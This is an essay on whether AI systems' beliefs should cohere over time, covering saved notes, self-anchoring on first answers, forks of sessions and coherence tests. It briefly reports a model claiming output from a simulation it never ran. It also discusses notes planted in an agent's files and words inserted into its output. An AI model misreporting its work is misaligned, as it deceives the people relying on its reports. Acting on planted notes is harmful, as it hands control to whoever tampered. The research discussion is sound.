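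In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, a method for neural networks that works on this principle. After a network learns one task, the method stores its weights and an estimate of how much each one matters to that task. During training on the next task, it penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most. In a real network, the penalty can only approximate the effect of the missing data from the first task.

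The training methods described above protect earlier learning in other ways. Slocum and colleagues mix the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brings up the implanted claim when it is irrelevant. Sutradhar and Roger include ordinary questions in their training and reward the model for giving the same answers as the original model. Such protection is needed, since Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, even though their training contained no evidence about most of these.

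In all these methods, the old value affects training only through something stored, such as a penalty, a set of web pages or the original model's answers. The past still seems to constrain what the model should believe now, because the estimate is 3 rather than 5 as a result of observations that are gone. But training would have gone the same way if an engineer had typed in the 2 and the 100 without any observations. A time-slice theorist can therefore accept the method and treat the stored numbers as a summary of evidence that the system still has.

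The two views give different answers only if we delete the penalty as well as the data. On Carr's strict principle, all the evidence the system ever received still counts, so the estimate ought to be 3, even though nothing left in the system could lead it to that number. On the time-slice view, 5 is the right estimate for a system that has only the new observations, though its developers may have been careless to delete the rest. The time-slice verdict is easier to accept here than with Ada and Ben, because few people would fault a program for not using numbers that someone has erased. Carr could reply that a system that loses its data falls short of an ideal, whoever is to blame.

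It is also unclear whose state the penalty belongs to. The 2 and the 100 are in the training program, and the finished model may contain only the 3. If the agent is the model alone, its present state doesn't include what justified the change during training, or how many observations the new estimate is worth. That number affects how much later evidence should change the estimate. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both have credence 0.5 in heads on the next toss. If both started from a uniform prior, one more head should raise the first person's credence to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.51.

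Li and colleagues tested whether language models keep track of this difference for evidence in the context. They showed nine models 64 coin tosses, then some new ones, and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses its earlier belief was worth. For an ideal observer, it would be worth 64 however the evidence was presented. When the models saw the tosses written out one by one, the belief was worth between 20 and 53. When they saw only the totals, it was worth between 9 and 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how firmly to hold it by rereading the text each time. When the models first wrote the counts into the context as part of their reasoning, the belief was worth between 58 and 67 tosses, whether they had seen the individual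 tosses or only the totals.

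## When should a system rely on its own records?

Writing down the counts helped the models that Li and colleagues tested because it put the evidence into the context, where the models could use it. Many records are less complete. Suppose an AI agent that plans trips is checking whether a museum is open this week or closed for repairs. On Monday it looks at a webcam picture, decides the museum is probably open, and saves the note "Museum open this week: credence 0.8". On Tuesday a new session loads the note. The picture is gone and did not change the model's weights, so the note is all that remains of Monday's work. How far should the agent rely on it?

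### Testimony or memory

The agent could treat the note as testimony and ask how good the writer was at judging such pictures and whether anyone could have altered the file, just as it would with a note from a different system. Impartiality requires this, since it gives an agent's earlier opinions no more authority than anyone else's. The note then supports the conclusion only as far as the agent has reason to think such notes are accurate.

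In 1993, the philosopher Tyler Burge defended a different view, that memory that works properly preserves a belief along with its original justification. For example, a mathematician who proved a lemma an hour ago can just use it in a longer proof. She doesn't first argue that she seems to remember proving it, that her memory is usually good, and that the lemma is therefore probably true. According to Burge, her original proof still justifies her belief in the lemma. Her memory adds no evidence of its own, and she doesn't have to show that it is reliable unless she has a reason to doubt it.

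If we extend this view to records, the agent may carry on from Monday's conclusion as if it had just reached it, but the conclusion is only as well justified as it was on Monday. Suppose the agent never looked at the webcam on Monday and just guessed 0.8. If we treat the note as preserved belief, it can't justify a high credence on Tuesday, because storing a guess doesn't justify it. The note can still justify a high credence if we treat it as testimony, because such notes are usually sound and the agent can't tell that this one isn't.

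The two views also differ about long pieces of work. Suppose an agent relies on 20 earlier steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. If it treats them all as testimony, its credence that every step is right should be 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. On Burge's view, the agent doesn't automatically have to lower its credence in this way, but on either view, knowing how often long proofs go wrong is a reason for doubt.

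| Record | Treated as testimony | Treated as preserved belief |
|---|---|---|
| Saved note with only a conclusion | Weigh it by the reliability of such notes | Keep the conclusion unless there is reason for doubt |
| Log of evidence and reasoning | Check the reasoning, and ask how accurate the log is | Carry on from where the log stops |
| Earlier answer in the same conversation | Give it the weight of an equally reliable stranger's answer | Keep it, if the model really gave it and had good grounds |

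A file probably doesn't count as memory in Burge's sense, because the model has to read it, just as it reads everyone else's words. What a model learned in training is closer to human memory, since it can answer from its weights without consulting anything. Hedden says that the time-slice view can accommodate Burge's theory if remembering is a mental state. That reply might work for what is in the weights, but it is harder to apply to a file, which, like a diary, isn't obviously part of anyone's mental state.

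A log of reasoning may also fail to record the real basis for a model's answer. The blog post *Large Language Models Live in Time*, which its author labels "wild brainstorming", suggests that written reasoning gives a model a temporary history for its current answer, but warns that the model may have settled on the answer well before the written steps reach it. A later session can still check whether the logged reasons are good, even if they aren't how the model reached its answer.

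### A note that someone may have planted

We can work out what the agent should believe on Tuesday if we give the case some numbers. Let H be the proposition that the museum is open, and let e be the evidence that the webcam shows a queue at the door. Before looking, the agent has credence 0.5 in H. A queue has probability 0.8 if the museum is open and 0.2 if it is closed (people also wait there for a bus). Seeing the queue therefore gives it credence

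(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The agent saves the note if it sees a queue, and otherwise saves one saying that the museum is probably closed. But there is also a 10% chance that somebody has planted the favourable note, whatever the truth about the museum or the queue. So the agent would find this note if someone planted it, or if nobody interfered and there was a queue:

- probability of the note if the museum is open: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
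- probability of the note if it is closed: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Since H started at 0.5, the agent's credence on Tuesday should be

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.28) ≈ 0.75

The risk that the note was planted lowers the credence more than one might expect. Finding the note raises the probability that it was planted from 10% to about 18%, because a planted note would be there whether or not there was a queue, while a genuine one would be there only if there was a queue.

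This calculation treats the note as testimony, but a follower of Burge can accept the result, because the known risk of tampering is a reason for doubt that the agent has to take into account. The views disagree when the agent has no idea how often people tamper with its files. On Burge's view, the agent may keep its credence at 0.8 until it finds some ground for suspicion. If the note is testimony, the agent needs an opinion about the risk before it can use the note at all. If it thinks the note is as likely as not to have been planted, its credence should be only 0.6.

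Trusting by default is easier to defend for human memory than for an agent's files. Other people can't easily write to a person's memory, but users, operators and other programs may be able to write to an agent's notes, and some may want it to reach a particular conclusion. An agent that knows this has a reason to doubt its files, so on Burge's view it should usually weigh them as it would testimony.

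### Counting one picture twice

Suppose the webcam picture is still available on Tuesday. The agent looks at it and arrives at 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1 that the museum is open. Then it reads Monday's note, takes it at face value, and counts it as separate support of the same strength. That multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and its credence rises to

16 / 17 ≈ 0.94

Allowing for the 10% risk that the note was planted hardly helps, since the note still multiplies the odds by 0.82 / 0.28, or about 2.9, giving a credence of 0.92. The credence should be 0.8, because once the agent knows there was a queue, it would expect to find the note whether the museum was open or closed, so the note adds no further evidence.

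Like Alice's and Bob's reports in Hedden's example, the picture and the note have a common source. On Burge's view, the error of counting them as separate evidence shouldn't arise, because preserving a belief never adds evidence for it. Someone who treats records as testimony can also avoid the error, but has to keep track of where each record came from.

A note that gives only a conclusion makes it hard to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Monday's agent had used a second camera, on a different door, and the two queues were independent evidence, 0.94 would be the correct credence. Tuesday's agent can't tell from "credence 0.8" which camera it was based on. The problem gets worse if each session reads the file and then adds a note. After three notes, all based on one picture, an agent that treated them as independent would have odds of 64 to 1 and a credence of about 0.98. Recording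 the evidence along with the conclusion prevents this and lets a later session notice that an earlier one misjudged the picture.

Records can also mislead when some are missing. Suppose the agent checks three independent cameras, and two show a queue while the third shows an empty doorway. The empty doorway divides the odds by 4, so the evidence supports odds of 4 × 4 / 4, or 4 to 1, and a credence of 0.8. To save space, the software then deletes the note that conflicts with the other two. A later session that trusts the two remaining notes arrives at a credence of 0.94.

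Hedden discusses a human version of this, in which a man's racial bias makes him forget the evidence against something he wants to believe, and he later loses the bias too. Hedden thinks that neither the man nor his belief need then be irrational, unless the man has evidence of what caused the forgetting. He compares this with two other cases. In one, bias keeps someone away from the bookshops and conferences where he would have met the evidence. In the other, bias triggers a seizure that happens to erase the evidence from his memory. Hedden doesn't think the resulting belief is irrational in either case, and he doubts that anyone can explain, without circular reasoning, why it should be irrational when bias causes forgetting in the ordinary way. He grants that selective forgetting leaves the man worse off, and that his belief may not be knowledge even if it is true.

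By this reasoning, 0.94 is the right credence for a session that has no reason to suspect the deletion. On the strict principle Carr puts forward, the third camera is still part of the agent's evidence if the later session is the same agent, and the right credence is 0.8. But on both views, a session that knows how its software prunes notes should be more cautious. Operators can find out how the pruning works and describe it in the context, which gives the session more information than most people have about their own forgetting.

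### Seeing one's own first answer

Experiments show that some models give their own earlier answers too much weight. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

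Kumaran and colleagues could record a model's first answer and its confidence, then run the second stage as if the model had never answered. This design is impossible with people, who remember what they have just said. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often it changed its answer.

| Test | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
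|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with the data in the context | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21. The effect is clearest in the trials with blank advice, which gave the model no new information. When its first answer was hidden, its final confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal Bayesian observer. When the answer was shown, the model was overconfident by 0.21 on average and never changed its answer.

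This is very close to counting one picture twice. The model still had the question in its context and whatever it knew about the city in its weights, so its first answer only repeated what it could work out again. Neither view of records justifies the increase. If the answer is testimony, it has the same source as the model's present opinion, and if it is a preserved belief, it should keep its original justification without gaining any.

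Kumaran and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. If the model were just copying its earlier answer, it should also have copied a wrong answer that the researchers put in its place. But when the task was simply to choose which of two numbers was even, the model rejected the false first answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one. Models might also rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented some cities and put 400 pairs of cities and latitudes into the context, so that the model needed the context to answer. The effect was about as strong as before.

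Gemma gave a lot of weight to its own first answer, but no noticeable weight to that answer when the researchers said it had come from a different model of similar size. This violates Impartiality in a particularly unhelpful way. Another model's answer is at least partly independent evidence, since that model might know things that Gemma doesn't, whereas Gemma's own earlier answer couldn't provide new information.

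A general preference for its own opinions doesn't explain all of the model's behavior, because the model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence more than two and a half times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. The researchers found both this overreaction and the attachment to visible first answers in GPT-4o, and the attachment in o1-preview. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models, also reports that models may judge options in ways that favor their earlier choices.

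A system that has to check its own work may do better to answer again without seeing its first attempt, and compare the two answers afterwards. This keeps the first answer from influencing the second, although the two still aren't independent, because the same weights produced both.

### What a long conversation leaves behind

A model's context accumulates other material besides its earlier answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. Some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, or the other model tried to persuade them for ten rounds. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic on the web.

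GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debating and 72.7% after information-based persuasion, the most effective kind. Claude Sonnet 4 changed about a quarter in both cases. Reading had smaller effects, with a maximum of 27.2% for Grok 4, and research usually had smaller effects still. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool implied an opinion. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of these choices, so asking a model what it believes may not reveal how its context has affected it.

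These percentages count changes of mind, which aren't necessarily mistakes, since ten rounds of argument may contain good reasons. On the time-slice view, we should compare each answer with the evidence the model had at the time, and a difference between the two answers is not a fault in itself. Even a strict diachronic norm allows a change in response to new evidence. To show that a model changed its answer too much, we would need to know how much the arguments should have changed it, which is much harder to say for a moral dilemma than for a webcam picture.

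In the debates, Geng and colleagues told each model to take a side and defend it, so by the end its context contained several rounds of its own advocacy. These arguments are not a record of what the model believed, though someone reading the transcript could mistake them for one. As testimony, they are worth no more than a lawyer's speech for a client. To weigh them correctly, the model has to consider why it wrote them. That is easy while the instruction to take a side is still in the context, but it may be impossible once someone has saved the arguments without it.

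### Whose words are these?

On Burge's view, a model may keep an earlier conclusion only if the conclusion was its own. But users and developers can often insert words into a model's side of a conversation, which is called prefilling. In a standard language model, the internal states at each point depend only on the weights and the text so far, so they are the same whether the model wrote a word or someone else inserted it.

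This gives us a real version of the Ada and Ben case. Suppose two conversations contain identical text, but the model wrote "the museum is open" in one and a user inserted it in the other. The model is now in the same state in both, so on the time-slice view the same credence must be reasonable in both. On the preservation view, the model has an earlier conclusion to rely on in only one of them, although nothing in its present state could show which.

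A model can still detect when an inserted word doesn't fit. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on models made by his employer, Anthropic. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

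The model might have worked this out by rereading the sentence and finding no reason to say "bread". To see whether it also relied on its earlier internal states, Lindsey altered them. He found a pattern of internal activity that represents bread and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. The model then said more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the forced answer. This suggests that the model checks the word against what it had been about to say.

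Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey stresses that these abilities are very unreliable. In another of his tests, which asked the models directly whether they noticed an injected thought, the same two succeeded only about 20% of the time. Even a perfect check would miss a word inserted by a user if the model was likely to say it anyway, because there would be no mismatch to find. Someone who can alter the model's internal states can also make it accept a word it would otherwise have disowned, much as the guardians of Shangri-La replaced a traveller's memories.

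A saved note gives the model less evidence because it usually arrives without the conversation that led to it, so the model would have to recognize its own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at identifying which of them had written a text, and only four or five ever named themselves. Lindsey cites one study in which models could tell their own texts from those of other models and people, and another in which they just picked whichever answer they thought best. Since the results are mixed, a system shouldn't decide that a note is its own just because it sounds right. It needs outside evidence, such as a record of which program wrote the file and when.

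If a note is testimony, who wrote it matters only as a clue to whether it is reliable and whether it shares a source with another record. An agent can rely on a stranger's note if it has reason to think the stranger was careful, and it can distrust its own note if it knows that it often misreads pictures.

### Copies, forks and restored versions

Hedden's copying case used a teletransporter, but for AI systems ordinary software is enough. An operator can copy Monday's conversation and files into two new sessions, Left and Right, so that both start in the state the original session had reached, and then give each a different task. To apply a rule that requires you to keep to *your* earlier credences, we first have to decide whether Left, Right, both or neither is the original agent. As with Lefty and Righty, we can work out what either session should believe about the museum without deciding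 this.

Running one model in many conversations at once creates a different problem. When a new conversation starts, we have to know what the agent is before we can say whose earlier credences a diachronic norm would require it to respect.

| What counts as the agent | Earlier credences that would count |
|---|---|
| A single conversation | None |
| The weights | Those from every conversation with the same weights |
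| The weights and one user's saved files | Those from that user's conversations |

Treating the weights as the agent causes a problem even without diachronic norms. One user might show the model a queue outside the museum while another, in a separate conversation, shows it a notice about repairs. The model's credence that the museum is open might then be 0.8 in the first conversation and 0.3 in the second. Each credence fits the evidence in its own conversation, but a single agent that held both at once would be incoherent. It seems better to say that there are two agents, or at least two separate states of belief.

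Software can still load notes from both conversations into a third, which is similar to combining two people into one, though surgeons may never be able to do that. The new session can't adopt both earlier credences, 0.8 and 0.3, but if both conversations started at 0.5 and their evidence was independent, it can combine that evidence. The queue evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and the notice multiplies them by 3/7, which gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 and a credence of 0.63. Neither earlier conversation had that credence, and the calculation doesn't depend on which of them, if either, was the new session's past self.

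The state a person was in most recently is normally also the one from which her present state developed, but in a restored model these are different states. Suppose developers fine-tune a model in April, discover a fault, and go back to the March weights in May. The April version was in use just before, but the May model's weights did not develop from it. A diachronic norm that refers to the most recent credences would use those of the April version. Norms of the kind that Podgorski and Schwarz defend, which concern how one state develops into another, would use those of the March version. It is also clear how these norms apply to Left and Right, since both developed from the same conversation. The copying argument is therefore a weaker objection to them than to a rule about "your" old credences.

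The April version's notes may still be in the files when developers restore the March weights, so the restored model can read a later version's conclusions. Hedden's rule about deferring to experts covers this case. If the April version had all the restored model's evidence and more, and judged it well, the restored model should adopt its conclusions. But if the developers withdrew the April version because it was overconfident, the restored model should discount those conclusions.

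Someone who prefers Burge's view can also avoid questions about identity. Hedden observes that whether Lefty *knows* something may depend on how Pre first came to believe it, whether or not Lefty is Pre, as long as the belief passed from Pre to her in the right way. Likewise, if Monday's conclusion was well founded and software copies it accurately into ten sessions, its original justification could survive in all ten.

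When ten sessions of one model rely on the same picture, their agreement is still only one piece of evidence. If an operator asks them whether the museum is open and each reports a credence of 0.8, treating their answers as independent would give odds of more than a million to one, but the picture supports odds of only 4 to 1. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each had seen a picture from a different camera. It would still be weaker than agreement among ten unrelated observers, because sessions with the same weights may misread a picture in the same way.

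## Do the beliefs of trained systems cohere over time?

Geng and colleagues could count how often a long debate changed GPT-5's stated beliefs, but they couldn't tell how many of those changes were mistakes because nobody knew how strong the arguments were. One way to avoid this problem is to compare a model's updates with its own predictions. Reason and colleagues do this by testing the expected-future condition, under which a model is coherent if its current prediction matches the average of its expected later ones.

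### Learning from imagined evidence

We could check the museum visitor's coherence by arithmetic because we knew how she would respond to seeing the flag or not seeing it. Nobody can read this off a trained network's weights, so Reason and colleagues find it out by experiment:

1. Record the model's current prediction.
2. Have the model generate some new data, using the probabilities it now gives them.
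3. Update the model on these data and record its new prediction.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat the last two steps many times.
5. Compare the average of the new predictions with the current one.

The data have to be imaginary, because real data would also test whether the model's expectations are accurate. Suppose the visitor's credence that the flag is flying is 0.5. She conditionalizes correctly, so her credence in the hypothesis moves from 0.575 to 0.75 if she sees the flag and to 0.4 if she doesn't. If the flag actually flies on nine days out of ten, her later credences will average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.715. This differs from 0.575 because she misjudged how often the flag flies, even though she updated correctly.

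The difference between the current prediction and the average later one is hard to compare across models, because some models change their predictions much more than others in response to the same data. Reason and colleagues therefore divide it by how much the later predictions vary:

incoherence ratio = (systematic shift)² / spread

The shift is the average new prediction minus the current one, and the spread is the variance of the new predictions around their own average. Consider the visitor who would move from 0.575 to 0.65 if she saw the flag and to 0.4 if she didn't. Her later credences average 0.525, a shift of −0.05, and each is 0.125 away from that average. Her ratio is

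0.05² / 0.125² = 0.16

A coherent model has a ratio of 0. At a ratio of 1, systematic drift contributes as much to the model's movements as its response to the data does. If the visitor would fall to 0.525 whatever she saw, the spread would be zero and the ratio infinite. Erratic updating adds to the spread, so it lowers the ratio without removing the drift. We can use the ratio to rank models only when they face the same problem, because it depends on the problem.

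Reason and colleagues also test whether a model is exactly coherent, using an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and bets each round that the next update will drift in the same direction as the earlier ones. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researchers therefore reject coherence if the gambler reaches 20. If the gambler doesn't, the model may still be incoherent, since the drift may be too small to detect in the rounds available.

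### Accurate models that drift

Reason and colleagues applied both measures to several kinds of models on eight tables of real data, three for predicting a number and five for predicting a category. The test never rejected the exact Bayesian methods, and their ratios were indistinguishable from zero.

One or the other of two versions of TabPFN was the most accurate model on seven of the eight tables. TabPFN is a network trained in advance to make predictions from whatever table it is given. Like a language model in use, it keeps its weights fixed and takes in new rows through its context. Reason and colleagues measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, so lower is better.

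On all five category tables, however, its incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, which simplifies exact Bayesian updating by using a bell curve around the best-fitting parameters. The table gives medians over the category tables and ranks accuracy among eight models.

| Model | Incoherence ratio | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian logistic regression | 0.000 | 4 |
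| Full Laplace approximation | 0.004 | 4 |
| TabPFN, network alone | 0.071 | 2 |
| TabPFN, with its usual preprocessing | 0.126 | 2 |
| CatBoost, which combines decision trees | 0.273 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies similar cases | 0.883 | 8 |

TabPFN takes a lot of compute to run, so its figures come from a single split of each table into training and test data, while the other models' figures come from ten. TabPFN's figures are therefore less certain, although the gap between it and the Laplace approximation is large.

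A Bayesian design doesn't guarantee coherence either. BART, a Bayesian method that samples many sets of decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71 on the number tables, higher than the 0.47 for nearest neighbours. Most of BART's incoherence came from its random sampler, which gives noticeably different results when rerun on the same data. A plain logistic regression that uses only the best-fitting parameters had a median ratio below 0.01.

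### Choosing what to learn next

Incoherence can affect which data a model chooses to collect, because the model chooses by predicting how it will update. Suppose the visitor has credence 0.5 that the museum is open and has time to check either the flag or the car park. Checking the flag will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability. Checking the car park will move it to 0.9 whatever she sees, because just seeing the car park makes her hopeful.

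She could choose the check that she expects to reduce her uncertainty most. Measured in bits, her uncertainty is 1 at a credence of 0.5, about 0.81 at 0.75 or 0.25, and about 0.47 at 0.9. The expected reduction is therefore about 0.53 bits for the car park and 0.19 for the flag. Alternatively, she could measure how much she would learn from the *result* of each check, by starting from the uncertainty of her average later credence instead of her present one. For the car park that average is 0.9, so she would learn nothing from the result, while she would still learn 0.19 bits from the flag. The two rules always agree for a coherent visitor, because her average later credence equals her present one.

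Reason and colleagues compared versions of these rules on a model that approximates Bayesian updating by ignoring correlations between its parameters. The model started with 25 observations and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first rule, it ended up with worse data than if it had chosen at random, but with the second it did almost as well as exact Bayesian choice. Incoherence therefore did harm under the first rule, and the second rule avoided that harm. But when the observations were much less noisy, the second rule did no better than random choice, because the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong.

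They then tried eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial problems, in each of which the model chose one of ten batches of data. The rules disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but never for an exact Bayesian one. Models with higher incoherence ratios tended to have larger distortions in the first rule's scores. The ratio did not predict how much a disagreement would increase log loss, which depended mainly on how inaccurate the model was. Two models had almost the same ratio, about 0.010. For one of them, the rules disagreed on 80% of decisions, and each disagreement increased log loss by an average of 0.030. For the other, which was much more accurate, they disagreed on 26%, and the average increase was 0.0035.

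The first rule had higher average losses for all eight models, but it still led to the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements. Reason and colleagues consider incoherence a warning sign, but not conclusive.

### Answering the same question again

In language models, the context serves as the growing data. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the expected-future condition on artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random numbers. It found that the models violated the condition and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

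Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question many times in a row, one letter per line, with its earlier answers kept in the context. Before each answer, they read off the exact probability the model gave each option. If the model is coherent, each option's average probability over many runs should stay the same from one answer to the next.

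This is a weak requirement, since the model's own answers contain no information about the question. If the visitor spins a pointer that lands on "open" with probability 0.575 and says whatever it lands on, she learns nothing about the museum, so her credence shouldn't change at all. The expected-future condition requires only that the changes in her credence average out to zero.

Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities on one question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, drifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce this early drift, testing them on Llama and OLMo-3-7B, another small model, with 50 questions from three benchmarks. One was to add a few "seed" answers to the context from separate runs in which the model had answered the question normally. The other was to fine-tune the model to make its early predictions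 match its later ones. Combining the two worked best.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama got right.

| How it answered | CommonsenseQA | ARC (science) | TinyMMLU (mixed subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the normal way | 78.0 | 80.5 | 61.2 |
| Repeatedly | 50.0 | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| Repeatedly, after five seed answers | 78.0 | 80.7 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuned, after five seed answers | 77.0 | 80.5 | 62.2 |

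Kim and colleagues suggest that a model has a coherent "true" belief, which it reaches only after the early drift. The second row makes this hard to accept, because long runs of answers without seeds gave much worse results than asking once. If the settled probabilities are what Llama really believes, it gives better results when its answers don't reflect them. Some of the drift may instead have come from the strange instruction. The prompt included a sample output with a mixture of letters, which could have encouraged variety, although Kim and colleagues report that the models used it only as a guide to layout.

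Reducing drift didn't reliably improve calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On CommonsenseQA, five seed answers reduced drift, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.127 to 0.197. The gap fell to 0.067 when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. They conclude that satisfying the condition makes a model consistent with itself but doesn't guarantee that its confidence is justified.

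*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test that needs no repeated answers. It checks, across many questions, whether a model's credence before reasoning predicts the direction in which it changes after reasoning. If a model that leans towards a claim usually ends up leaning further, its opinions are becoming entrenched. However, the test uses the changes that actually occur, so inaccurate starting credences could also make the direction predictable. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in each of a hundred claims, of which only 60 are true. Good evidence will lower her credences on average even if she conditionalizes perfectly.

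### Evidence that ought to change a model's mind

A model that never changed its credences would pass the expected-future test, so we also need to know whether models respond correctly to real evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in two games.

In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Filbry and colleagues checked its credences against its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Suppose only a penguin and a sparrow remain, equally probable, and the model gives a "yes" to "Does it swim?" a probability of 0.95 for the penguin and 0.05 for the sparrow. After a "yes", these estimates imply a credence of 0.95 in the penguin. If the model reports 0.70, its credence is inconsistent with its estimates, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

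The other game, ProteinWorld, has an external standard. It uses invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The prompt gives the starting probability of each kind and the exact chances of every experimental result, so there is one correct set of credences.

The researchers first made five models answer without working through the problem. In both games, the models' credences were far from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian player. When three of the models could reason at length before answering, they did much better. With this reasoning, their credences were nearly exact in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, where Gemma-4-31B performed as well as the ideal player. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly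 consistent with itself for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the answer, so the player has to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it either approximated too roughly or reported the output of a simulation it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the ideal player.

These results suggest that reasoning models can update well. But at every step in ProteinWorld, the prompt contained the starting probabilities and all the results so far, so the model never had to carry a credence forward. It applied something like Hedden's rule rather than conditionalization as a diachronic rule. To test conditionalization, one would have to delete the old results and leave the model with only its latest credences and the new evidence.

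Models can also get worse at updating their beliefs as an interaction goes on. In repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B at first changed its beliefs by about the right amount but later changed them too little, according to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of how models infer what other players will do.

 

A time-slice theorist can describe this as a fault at each later moment, when the model's credence no longer fits the evidence in its context.

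### Incoherence at a single time

A model's beliefs can be incoherent at a single time, without any change of mind. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of related events, such as a share's return falling within various ranges the next day. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. A bookmaker can profit from this with bets placed all at once. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked across the models.

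Passing one kind of test doesn't mean passing the other. If the visitor always has credence 0.6 that the museum is open and 0.5 that it is closed, whatever she sees, she satisfies the expected-future condition for both claims but is incoherent at every moment, because her credences add up to 1.1. The visitor whose credence moves from 0.575 to 0.65 or 0.4 can have credences that add up to 1 all day.

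Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question in a separate session, so whether their results show one incoherent agent depends on what counts as the agent. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, usually more than half the sets of answers were incoherent. When they asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma. If each conversation is a separate agent, most of the inconsistency is between agents, like a disagreement between two people.

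### A breach of rationality or a practical cost

Someone who accepts conditionalization as a diachronic norm will say that an incoherent model goes wrong when it updates, because its new credence isn't the one its old credences committed it to. But a model can have a high incoherence ratio even if its credences have never actually changed. The imaginary updates all start from the same stored model, so a time-slice theorist can count a high ratio as a synchronic fault, a mismatch among the credences the model has at one time.

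She can also deny that it is a fault of rationality, as Hedden does with the visitor's betting losses. A model that collects poor data because it will later interpret them differently is at a practical disadvantage, and engineers would have good reason to fix it, but its credences could still be reasonable at every moment.

The finding that the harm depends mainly on accuracy fits this second reading well, but a defender of diachronic norms can reply that contradictory beliefs are irrational even when they do no harm, so the seriousness of a breach need not depend on how much harm it does. The measurements can't settle this dispute. They also apply to procedures that nobody would call irrational, such as nearest neighbours, which has no beliefs. To call TabPFN irrational, we would first need an argument like that of Hofweber and colleagues to show that its predictions express beliefs.

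One of the experiments counts against a narrow-scope norm, on which the earlier state determines what the later one should be. Reason and colleagues studied a method that saves computation by summarising its data with a small number of chosen points. When new data arrive, it can keep the old points or choose new ones. Both versions start with identical predictions. With 14 points, choosing new ones gave a higher incoherence ratio than keeping the old ones (0.45 compared with 0.066), but the updated predictions were closer to the exact Bayesian ones (an average error of 0.12 compared with 0.17). The version that kept the old points was more faithful to its earlier state, but that state was based on a poor summary of the data. A wide-scope norm can allow for this, since it doesn't specify which of the two predictions should change.

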